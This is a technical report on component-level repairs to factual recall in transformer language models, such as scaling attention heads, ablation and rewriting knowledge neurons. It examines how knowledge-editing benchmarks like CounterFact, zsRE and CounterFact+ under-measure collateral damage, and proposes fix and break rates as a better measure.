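# Collateral damage from component-level repairs to factual recall in language models

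## Factual recall, component-level repairs and what they can damage

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit a huge body of writing. This also stores a great deal of factual knowledge in the weights. Researchers call the use of that knowledge *factual recall*. For example, given "The capital of France is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris".

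Language models often fail to recall facts, sometimes even when the right answer is present somewhere inside the model. Some researchers therefore try to correct errors by strengthening or weakening only a few internal parts. These parts, called *components*, can be attention heads, MLP neurons, or the outputs of whole MLP layers (all explained in the next paragraphs). A *repair* is an intervention on chosen components meant to turn a wrong factual answer into the right one. *Collateral damage*, or a side effect, is any worsening outside the errors that the repair targets. A repair has high *specificity* if it leaves everything but its target unchanged.

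### How a transformer completes "The capital of France is"

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each position in the prompt then carries its vector up through the layers, and every component on the way adds something to it. This running sum is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

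$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h a_i^{l,h} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m_i^l$ the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron). Nothing in the sum overwrites anything, although a component can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. A head computes

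$$a_i^{l,h} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive numbers that sum to one, and the head calculates them afresh for each prompt; they settle how much position $i$ draws from each earlier position $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ comes from training and stays fixed. It settles what the head copies once it attends somewhere. An MLP works on one position at a time:

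$$m_i^l = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

Each neuron $u$ has an activation $n_u$, which is large when the residual stream matches the neuron's input weights. The neuron multiplies its output weights, a fixed vector $w_u$, by $n_u$ and adds the result to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position (the one for "is") by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per word in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or *logit*, $z_w$ for each word $w$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $P(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Since the final vector is a sum, so is each logit. Leaving aside a normalisation step,

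$$z_w = \sum_c f_c \cdot W_U[w]$$

where $f_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position (the prompt's original vector counts as one more term). One can therefore ask how much any single head or neuron pushes directly towards "Paris". Most repairs begin with that question.

There is a fairly complete account of how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, answers the capital question. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested it on 15 phrasings of the question for 15 countries. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average over prompts about other countries and measured how far the right capital's logit moved. Two heads mattered most, head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10 (counting from zero). Both attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the last position, so that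 at layer 9 "France" becomes a visible candidate for the next word. At layer 10 "Paris" overtakes it because that layer's MLP moves the residual stream away from "France" and towards "Paris". The MLP's full output is almost perpendicular to the vectors for both words. But when Lv and colleagues separated out the part that is not just a reweighting of what the heads had written, and projected it onto the plane of the two word vectors, it pointed nearly straight from the country to the capital (a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 is the same direction).

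Head 8 of layer 9 also maps some countries to their capitals by itself, so the division of labour is less clean than this account suggests. In larger models, more of the processing happens before the last position is involved. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. They found that early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token, whichever attribute the prompt asks for. For example, the vector for "Iron Man" decodes to words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "suit". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share of subject-related words by about 88%, against less than 30% for switching off attention. Information about the relation ("capital of") then reaches the last position,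 and attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute. In GPT-2, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top word in 68% of queries, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. Geva and colleagues therefore attribute the last step mainly to attention heads, whereas the account of GPT-2 small attributes it to an MLP. The right answer may well differ by model and by question.

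Two later papers suggest that a fact does not have a single location that a repair could target. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, showed that Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, reaches its answer by adding up several contributions, most of which would not be enough alone. Some attention heads promote attributes of the subject and others promote every plausible answer to the relation. The model picks the correct answer because both kinds of head promote it. The subject heads act whatever the prompt asks, so a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks which country he comes from. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers through which the subject must pass for the model to answer correctly. On 2,000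 facts for each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the sets averaged about six and eight steps, often with gaps. In more than 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers also sufficed. It is unclear whether the models use these spare routes in ordinary operation.

### The repair operations

Let $f$ be the output vector of a component, which can be a head ($a$), a single neuron ($n_u w_u$), or an MLP layer ($m$). The repair literature uses a few operations on $f$.

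| Operation | What it does | Change on a given prompt | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $f \leftarrow \alpha f$ | $(\alpha - 1) f$ | during a run |
| Zero ablation | $f \leftarrow 0$ | $-f$ | during a run |
| Mean ablation | $f \leftarrow \bar f$ (average over many prompts) | $\bar f - f$ | during a run |
| Adding a vector | $z \leftarrow z + \beta\sigma\theta$ | $\beta\sigma\theta$ | during a run |
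| Rewriting output weights | $w_u \leftarrow w_u + \delta$ | $n_u \delta$ | permanent |

The *scaling factor* $\alpha$ multiplies a component's output, so 1 leaves the component unchanged, 2 doubles its output, 0 removes it, and a negative value reverses its direction. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, set neurons to 0 or doubled them. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, multiplied a single attention head's contributions from every position, which is equivalent to scaling its output. A narrower variant multiplies only the attention weight on one token, such as the country's name, so only that token's term in the head's sum changes.

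*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution. Ferrando and colleagues warn that replacing that contribution with zero can push the model's activations outside their normal range, in which case some of the harm comes from the method itself. Replacing it with its average keeps the component's typical contribution and removes only what was particular to the prompt.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) adds a vector to a head's activation, replacing $z$ with $z + \beta\sigma\theta$. Here $z$ is the activation before the head's output matrix maps it back into the residual stream, $\theta$ is a direction that separates true answers from false ones, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\beta$ is the strength. (The paper writes $\alpha$ for the strength, and the value that means no change is 0, not 1 as it is for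 scaling.) The shift is the same for every prompt, whereas scaling has no effect where the component's output is already zero.

The repair in the last row edits the weights. If a neuron fires on prompts about France, adding to its output weights a $\delta$ that points towards "Paris" pushes the model towards "Paris" on those prompts, and also on any other prompt that activates the neuron. Dai and colleagues changed facts this way.

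Repairs applied during a run need software that intercepts a component's output and replaces it before the next layer receives it. The stored weights do not change, so removing the interception restores the original model. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets users switch the repair on and off in the middle of a computation. But Li and colleagues show that their shift can instead be stored in the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), and multiplying a head's output matrix by $\alpha$ has the same effect as scaling the head on every run. A repair that is always on does the same damage whether it is stored in the model or applied during the run. Only a repair applied selectively can spare the prompts it skips, and that requires a way to identify those prompts.

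### Repairs and edits

An *edit* is a change to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact with another. If a company appoints a new chief executive and the model still gives the old name, an edit would aim to replace it with the new one. In the standard example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) modified the weights of MLP layers in the middle of a model to update specific facts.

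A repair instead assumes that the model already holds the right fact but something keeps it from coming out. Some evidence supports this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of LLaMA-7B and tested them on a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The classifiers told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own generated answers. This gap probably overstates how much the model knows but doesn't express, since a classifier that guesses between true and false is right half the time.

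The difference matters for side effects. An edit targets one subject and one relation and should leave everything else unchanged, whereas a repair usually targets a whole class of errors and applies the same $\alpha$ to every prompt, including those the model already answered correctly. The two overlap in practice. For example, Dai and colleagues use a component-level method to make an edit when they rewrite a neuron's weights to replace a fact.

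### Where damage can appear

There are four places to look, and each needs its own kind of score.

- Facts with the same relation. After a repair that makes the model name Paris as the capital of France, it starts to name Sydney as the capital of Australia.
- Unrelated facts, which include other facts about the same subject. The repaired model now gives the wrong chemical symbol for sodium.
- Fluency, the ability to produce and predict ordinary text. In a paragraph about a walk in the woods, the repaired model drops in the names of cities and repeats half-sentences.
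- Other abilities, such as arithmetic, translation or following instructions. The model used to add three-digit numbers correctly and now gets many of the sums wrong.

Small invented numbers show how a single intervention can cure one prompt and spoil another. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris" whenever the prompt mentions France, much like the subject heads in Pythia. On "The capital of France is", the model gives "a" a logit of 10.4 and "Paris" 10.0, so it carries on with "a". Doubling the head lifts "Paris" to 11.0 and the error is gone. On "The currency of France is the", the model had "euro" at 9.5 and "Paris" at 9.0. Doubling the head lifts "Paris" to 10.0, and the model now names a city as a currency. (This ignores whatever later layers do with the altered stream, which can make things better or worse.)

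Testing a repair only on known errors shows which answers it fixes but not which correct answers it breaks, because the test includes only questions the model already got wrong. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a repair might fix half of the 100 errors but break 6% of the 900 correct answers. The model would then gain 50 correct answers and lose 54.

A higher success rate on the errors is not reassuring either. If the right answer to every error in the collection were "London", a repair that made the model answer "London" to everything would score 100%, the same as a perfectly specific repair. Choosing $\alpha$ by its score on known errors also gives no reason to stop at a gentle value, because the score does not penalize harsh ones.

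Yu and colleagues tuned the scaling of one head on prompts about capital cities, where it worked very well. When they applied the same scaling to a broader set of facts, the model gave more answers that were neither the remembered fact nor the one in the prompt. Tests of factual recall are even less likely to catch damage to fluency and other abilities, because they usually check only a single word or a short name, and a model can get that right and then be unable to finish the sentence.

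## How knowledge-editing benchmarks score side effects

Knowledge-editing benchmarks test for side effects because an edit that changes one singer's workplace from Vienna to London is not much use if the model then says that everyone else who worked in Vienna worked in London too. These tests are a likely starting point for scoring repairs, but they assume an intervention with one target fact, and some of them give misleading results for repairs.

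### CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test their own editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the vector for a subject produces a new output. For each of the dataset's 21,919 records, the editor must insert a false fact. This is harder than earlier tests, in which the model often already assigned a high probability to the new fact.

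Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, reproduce one of the records. It is about Selma Kurz, a soprano who worked in Vienna, and the edit changes her workplace to London. A record contains several kinds of prompt:

- The edit prompt, here "Selma Kurz was employed in".
- Two paraphrases of it, such as "Selma Kurz took up work in".
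- Ten *neighbourhood prompts* about other subjects with the same relation and the same true answer. One of them is "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of", and the answer should still be Vienna after the edit.
- A few openings that get the model to write a longer passage about the subject.

Meng and colleagues found the neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for subjects that share the true answer. They expected these subjects to have internal vectors close to the edited subject's, which would make a change to the MLP's weights more likely to affect them than to affect random subjects.

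Let $P'$ be the edited model's probabilities, $o^c$ the true answer ("Vienna") and $o^*$ the new one ("London"). The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The efficacy score, paraphrase score and neighbourhood score are averages over the matching prompts $p$:

$$\text{ES} = \underset{\text{edit prompts}}{\text{mean}}\ \mathbf{1}\{P'(o^* \mid p) > P'(o^c \mid p)\}$$

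$$\text{PS} = \underset{\text{paraphrases}}{\text{mean}}\ \mathbf{1}\{P'(o^* \mid p) > P'(o^c \mid p)\}$$

$$\text{NS} = \underset{\text{neighbours}}{\text{mean}}\ \mathbf{1}\{P'(o^c \mid p) > P'(o^* \mid p)\}$$

The edit succeeds if "London" is more likely than "Vienna" for Kurz, and it counts as leaving Leibniz unaffected if "Vienna" is still more likely than "London" for him. Meng and colleagues combine the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores into a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. When they fine-tuned one MLP layer of GPT-J on the new fact, efficacy was 100.0 and the paraphrase score 96.6, but the neighbourhood score was 10.3 and the harmonic mean 25.5.

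Before any edit, GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, has a neighbourhood score of 78.1 rather than 100, because it sometimes gives the wrong word a higher probability than the right one. ROME lowers the score by 2.7 points, to 75.4, and fine-tuning lowers it by almost 38, to 40.4.

For fluency, Meng and colleagues let the edited model write text and compute an entropy over its n-grams, which are runs of two or three words:

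$$\text{GE} = -\sum_k f(k) \log_2 f(k)$$

Here $f(k)$ is n-gram $k$'s share of all n-grams in the text, and the final score is a weighted average of the entropies for word pairs and triples. The entropy is 0 for a text that repeats one word and $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits for a text with 100 word pairs, all different. The published scores are apparently in hundredths of a bit, and unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6. Fine-tuning GPT-J lowered its score from 621.8 to 387.8, and one of the resulting texts consists mostly of the word "Frankfurt".

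This entropy detects only repetition. Fifteen volunteers compared text from GPT-2 XL after ROME with text after constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move. They were 1.3 times less likely to rate the ROME text as the more fluent, although the two methods had nearly identical entropies (621.9 and 621.4). Fluent text can also get the subject completely wrong. After constrained fine-tuning to place Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL described the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues call this "essence drift" and acknowledge that it is easier to spot by reading than to measure.

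### zsRE and its random questions

An older benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers. One record asks in which year the Panzer 58 tank entered service (1958). To test *locality*, another word for specificity, the record adds a randomly chosen question, in this case about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended, a strike by Aboriginal workers in Australia. The score is the share of these extra questions that the edited model answers correctly:

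$$\text{locality} = \underset{\text{extra questions } q}{\text{mean}}\ \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_o P'(o \mid q) = y_q\}$$

where $y_q$ is the answer in the dataset.

On zsRE's questions about random facts, GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of seven methods. Plain fine-tuning lowered this score by only one percentage point, but it nearly halved the neighbourhood score on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues conclude that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because a random fact is rarely close enough to the edited one to be affected.

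Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited, instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and had another model judge the replies. Only 33% agreed with the dataset's answers. On the other questions, the benchmark tests whether an edit preserves knowledge that the model never had. Even where Llama 3 agreed with the dataset, a strict comparison scored it at 0.5%, because it worded its answers differently.

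Editing papers often use a more lenient version of the score. They feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and count how often it predicts the next token. But once the model has seen "Massachusetts", it is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" no matter who the question is about. Llama 3 got 37.6% of the tokens right on questions where its own reply disagreed with the dataset. The score can even improve while the model's predictions change. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. The token score rose from 38.6% to 43.3%, but the model's most likely next word had changed for 54% of the questions.

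### Drift that a two-word comparison does not register

CounterFact has a similar weakness, since its neighbourhood score depends only on which of two words is more likely. For the Leibniz prompt, those words are "Vienna" and "London". Leibniz spent most of his career in Hanover and only a few years in Vienna, so a model that answers "Hanover" is right, but the score ignores that answer. If an edit makes the model say "Berlin" instead, the score stays the same as long as "Vienna" remains more likely than "London".

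Liu and colleagues compare the edited model with the original one instead of with an answer key. One of their measures is the share of prompts on which the most likely next word is the same as before. They extend this to the overlap between the two models' $k$ most likely words, for $k$ of 5 or 10. They also report the KL divergence

$$D = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

where $P$ is the original model's distribution over the next word and $P'$ the edited model's. It is 0 if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart.

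The table has a selection of their CounterFact results for Llama 3 after 2,000 edits, in percent.

| Editor | Efficacy | Neighbourhood score | Same most likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 |
| RLedit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 |

MEMIT lowers the neighbourhood score by only 1.6 points, but it changes the model's first choice of word on almost a quarter of the neighbourhood prompts. WISE and PMET have nearly the same neighbourhood score, although WISE almost never changes the first choice (partly because it changes so little overall) and PMET changes it on about four prompts in ten. RLedit scores 49.2 even though the edited model's first choice matches the original's on only 2.6% of prompts. A model that picked between two words at random would score about 50.

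Liu and colleagues tested their measures by varying the strength of a penalty in MEMIT that limits how much an edit changes the MLP's response to other facts. Across a 10,000-fold range, the share of unchanged first choices for the next word went from 74.1% to 95.4%, while the neighbourhood score only moved between 87.1 and 89.7. The new measures are therefore much more sensitive, but the changes they detect are not necessarily harmful. If the original model continues a sentence with "the" and the edited one goes straight to "Vienna", the first choice has changed but the reader has lost nothing. The measures also cover only the first word after the prompt.

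### Putting the edit in front of the question

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they miss damage that appears when the subject is mentioned. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. After they used ROME to teach a small GPT-2 that the Louvre is in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such associations "loud facts".

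Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For the Kurz record, the new prompt would be "Selma Kurz was employed in London. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of". The scoring rule is unchanged. These are the neighbourhood scores in percent, with one edit at a time:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
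|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also lose 20 to 26 points, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues attribute to recency bias, a tendency to repeat words that have just appeared. That part of the drop doesn't measure the effect of editing. ROME loses 46 points on GPT-J and 62 on GPT-2 XL, so more than half of its drop is beyond what the longer prompt causes by itself. The ranking also changes, with constrained fine-tuning last or joint last on CounterFact but best on CounterFact+. This may be partly because its edits are weaker. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, they carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases.

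Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured KL divergence on neighbourhood prompts. For ROME on GPT-J, it was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact. For MEMIT, it was about eleven times as high, even though MEMIT had seemed the most specific of the three editors.

### Other facts about the same subject

The neighbours in CounterFact are always subjects other than the edited one. The dataset does not test whether a model still gives Selma Kurz's correct birthplace after an edit to another fact about her. This is a gap because the vector for a subject's last token carries many of the subject's attributes, and ROME and MEMIT edit what an MLP adds to that vector.

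FINE-KED, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests whether an edit damages other facts about the same subject. It has 3,085 edits, each paired with a second fact about the edited subject. One edit changes the name of Mitch McConnell's father, and the test is whether the model still gives the United States as McConnell's country of citizenship. The right answer must be the model's first choice, not just rank above one alternative. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 80.9% before editing. After editing, it scored 53.0% with ROME, 61.5% with MEMIT and 65.6% with AlphaEdit, an editor that tries to confine its changes to directions that unrelated facts do not use. On CounterFact, the neighbourhood score for the same three editors fell by only 5 to 9 points, from 85.9 to between 77.3 and 80.9. FINE-KED's scoring is also stricter, so the shared subject cannot be assumed to explain the whole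 difference.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures damage more directly. If an athlete's team changes, some related facts should change too, but the athlete's nationality should not. Among the related facts that should not change, the *negative ripple rate* is the share that the model had right before the edit and wrong after it. Across five editors on GPT-J, the rate averaged 64.7%, and the lowest was 54.5%. This is a severe test because the facts are closely related to the edited one, but the damage is much larger than the few points that CounterFact shows.

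### General abilities after thousands of edits

These tests measure only factual recall, so researchers commonly use GLUE to check a model's other abilities. GLUE is a set of language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a sentence is grammatical. A single edit rarely lowers GLUE scores visibly, but thousands of edits in a row do.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3, in 100 rounds of 100. With MEMIT and a variant called RECT, performance on GLUE was close to zero after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000.

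After 10,000 edits, the ruined MEMIT model had a CounterFact efficacy of 62.3, a paraphrase score of 55.0 and a neighbourhood score of 48.1, down from 89.7 before editing. A model with no knowledge left would get roughly the same scores, because each is based on a choice between two words, so a ruined model could be mistaken for the result of mediocre editing. On zsRE, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the same procedure resulted in an efficacy of 0.08% and a locality of 1.4%, compared with 31.8% for the unedited model.

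The order in which the edits arrive matters as well as their number. Liu and colleagues made their 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, and the neighbourhood score hardly moved. When Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in 20 rounds, the model was stable for about ten rounds and had almost completely collapsed by the last. (Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which probably doesn't explain such a large difference.)

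The 2026 paper traces the collapse to the weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple input-output mappings of different strengths, and the strongest contribute the most to general performance. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the strongest mappings, with 5% of the total strength, Llama 3 still reached about 63% of its original GLUE performance. Random noise of a fixed size did far more harm when added to the strong mappings than to the weak ones. Repeated edits slowly rotate the strong mappings until they are nearly perpendicular to the originals. In GPT-J, the overall size of one edited matrix also grew from 106 to almost 21,000 over 10,000 edits. An add-on that removes the part of each edit that touches the strong mappings preserved about 86% of GLUE performance on average. But even with this protection, MEMIT's neighbourhood score on Llama 3 dropped from 89.7 to 62.2, so a model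 can pass a test of general ability after losing much of its specificity.

A repair is usually one intervention with a fixed strength, so these results do not predict the effect of doubling an attention head's output. But a repair that is always on is also active during the GLUE tasks, so it would be odd to test general abilities after edits but not after repairs.

### What changes when the intervention is a repair

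Suppose a model wrongly says that Selma Kurz worked in London, and someone doubles an attention head to make it answer "Vienna". A natural check for side effects is whether this harms the model's answers about the neighbours in her CounterFact record.

All of those neighbours worked in Vienna, so the neighbourhood score can miss the damage a repair does. If the doubled head pushes the model towards "Vienna" on every question about workplaces, the model does better on Leibniz and the score goes up, even though the model may now also answer "Vienna" for Samuel Pepys, who worked in London. CounterFact's choice of neighbours makes sense for an edit that lowers "Vienna" and raises "London", because the answers at risk are those about people who worked in Vienna. A repair raises "Vienna" and lowers "London", so the answers most at risk are those about people for whom the model's old wrong answer,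 "London", is correct.

CounterFact already contains some of the material for a better test. One record, printed by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English and includes "attribute prompts" about people whose mother tongue really is English, such as George Orwell. If a model wrongly gave her mother tongue as English, a study of repairs could use these prompts as neighbours. But CounterFact draws its false answers at random from plausible ones, so the model's real mistake will often be different. A repair study should therefore first record the model's actual answer and then find subjects for whom it is true. For example, if a repair weakens a model's tendency to repeat a country's name when asked for its capital, the obvious neighbours are Luxembourg and Singapore, where that answer is correct.

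Comparing two words is an even bigger problem for repairs than for edits. In an invented example using the Leibniz prompt, "Vienna" has a probability of 0.20 and "London" 0.04 before a repair. Afterwards, "the" has 0.70, "Vienna" 0.03 and "London" 0.01. The model no longer names a city, but the score is perfect because "Vienna" is still more likely than "London". This could realistically happen, since strengthening certain heads does push answers towards "the".

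Measures of drift such as the KL divergence would detect this, but they penalize every change, including the corrections a repair is meant to make. The KL divergence is therefore useful for evaluating a repair only on prompts that the model already got right, or on ordinary text.

The CounterFact+ test can be adapted to repairs. CounterFact+ puts the edited sentence in front of the question, but a repair has no edited sentence. The prompt can instead begin with text that the repaired component responds to, perhaps the name of a country. For example, one can give the repaired model "The capital of France is Paris. The currency of Japan is the" and check whether it answers "yen".

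### Fix rate, break rate and the net change

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to grade the model's actual answers before and after the repair, on a mix of questions it originally got right and wrong. The *fix rate* $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the repair makes right. The *break rate* $b$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

Let $p$ be the model's accuracy before the repair. Of the questions it got right, a share $1-b$ stay right, and these make up $p(1-b)$ of the whole set. Of the questions it got wrong, a share $f$ become right, which adds $(1-p)f$. The new accuracy is

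$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

and subtracting $p$ gives the net change:

$$p' - p = (1-p)f - pb$$

The repair helps if $f/b > p/(1-p)$. So the better the model already was, the larger the fix rate has to be relative to the break rate. With a fix rate of 25% and a break rate of 5%, the same repair can be good or bad:

| Accuracy before ($p$) | Gained | Lost | Net change (points) | Fix rate must exceed break rate by a factor of |
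|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | +10 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 4.95 | −4.7 | 99 |

The two effects cancel at $p = f/(f+b)$, which is about 83% here.

The value of $p$ depends as much on the test set as on the model. If a study collects only errors, $p$ is 0 and the formula reduces to the fix rate. If half the answers in the test set are right, a repair with a 25% fix rate and a 5% break rate appears to gain 10 points, but it would lose 2 points for a user whose questions the model answers correctly 90% of the time. It is therefore best to report $f$ and $b$ separately, so that readers can put in their own $p$. This still assumes that both rates are about the same on the user's questions as in the study, which may well be false if the study's errors were all about capital cities.

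A small net change can also result from many larger changes that mostly cancel out. On GPT-2 XL, ROME lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1 to 75.4. That drop could mean that about 3.5% of the passing neighbours failed and none of the failing ones passed, or that 10% of the passing neighbours failed and 23% of the failing ones passed. In an appendix, Meng and colleagues ask how many unrelated facts the model used to get right and now gets wrong. This is a break rate, which they call "drawdown", but their tables list only the overall accuracy.

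The negative ripple rate that Huang and colleagues report comes closer to measuring the break rate. Its numerator counts right answers that became wrong, but its denominator counts every fact that should have stayed the same, even those the model got wrong before the edit. In this report's notation it equals $pb$, so the break rate is at least as high.

Fix and break rates depend on how one grades the answers. Exact matching marked almost all of Llama 3's replies wrong, even when they agreed with the dataset, and it would count a repair that only changed the wording as fixing some answers and breaking others. A grader that looks at a single word would mark "the Austrian capital, Vienna" wrong because it starts with "the". It is better to let the model write a short answer and judge its meaning. If the model samples its words, some answers will change even without a repair, and running the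 unmodified model twice shows how many.

Small samples are also a problem because breaks are rare by design. At 90% accuracy and the rates in the table, a set of 100 questions would contain about 2 or 3 fixes and 4 or 5 breaks, too few to tell a harmful repair from a helpful one.

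## Knowledge neurons: amplifying, zeroing and rewriting them

Individual MLP neurons are the smallest components that repairs target, so changing them might do the least damage. Dai and colleagues made that case with *knowledge neurons*, their term for the handful of neurons that they argued store a given fact. They worked on BERT, an older model that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___". BERT has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, and only a few of them should matter for recalling the answer, Baku.

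### How the method picks about four neurons per fact

Let $P(n)$ be the probability of the right answer when neuron $u$ has activation $n$, and let $\bar n_u$ be its activation in the unmodified model. Dai and colleagues score the neuron with a technique called *integrated gradients*:

$$\text{Attr}(u) = \bar n_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar n_u)}{\partial n_u}\, d\alpha$$

The scaling factor $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At each point the gradient gives the slope of the answer's probability, and the integral adds up the slopes (in practice over 20 steps). Because only one neuron varies in this definition, the integral has a simple value:

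$$\text{Attr}(u) = P(\bar n_u) - P(0)$$

The score is how much the probability of the right answer would drop if someone zeroed this one neuron. If "Baku" has a probability of 0.20 and would fall to 0.15 with the neuron zeroed, the neuron scores 0.05.

Some high-scoring neurons respond to the wording of a prompt and have nothing to do with the fact. The method filters them out by comparing several phrasings. The dataset, ParaRel, has on average 8.63 phrasings per relation, such as "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[X] is a product of [Y]". A neuron passes for one phrasing if its score reaches a set fraction of the top score, and it counts as a knowledge neuron if it passes for enough phrasings. In the first version of the paper, the thresholds were 30% of the top score and half the phrasings, which left an average of 5.99 neurons per fact. The average in the published version is 4.13.

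This filter can keep neurons that cause side effects when edited. All the phrasings of a fact express the same relation, so a neuron that promotes capital cities in general will pass the filter for Azerbaijan and for every other country. The score also doesn't measure the neuron's effect on any answer but the right one.

### Doubling and zeroing

In the published version, doubling the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 31.17% on average, and zeroing them lowered it by 29.03%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.20 would rise to about 0.26 or fall to about 0.14.

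The drop after zeroing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers this probability. Doubling is a fairer test, since the selection only uses activations between zero and the normal value. But an average rise of 31% doesn't show how many answers changed. If a wrong word has a probability of 0.40, for example, raising "Baku" from 0.20 to 0.26 leaves the answer wrong.

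The experiment scored only the targeted fact, so it provides no fix rate, break rate or measure of specificity. In the first version, Dai and colleagues also tested one unrelated fact for each targeted fact under the same intervention. Zeroing the neurons changed the results by −37.03% for targeted facts and −0.39% for unrelated ones. Doubling them changed the results by +46.42% and −0.15%, respectively. Dai and colleagues concluded that the neurons are "exclusive" to their facts.

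That conclusion is too strong. Like zsRE's random questions, the check covered unrelated facts, which are the least likely to be damaged. Its result is also an average, in which gains and losses can cancel out.

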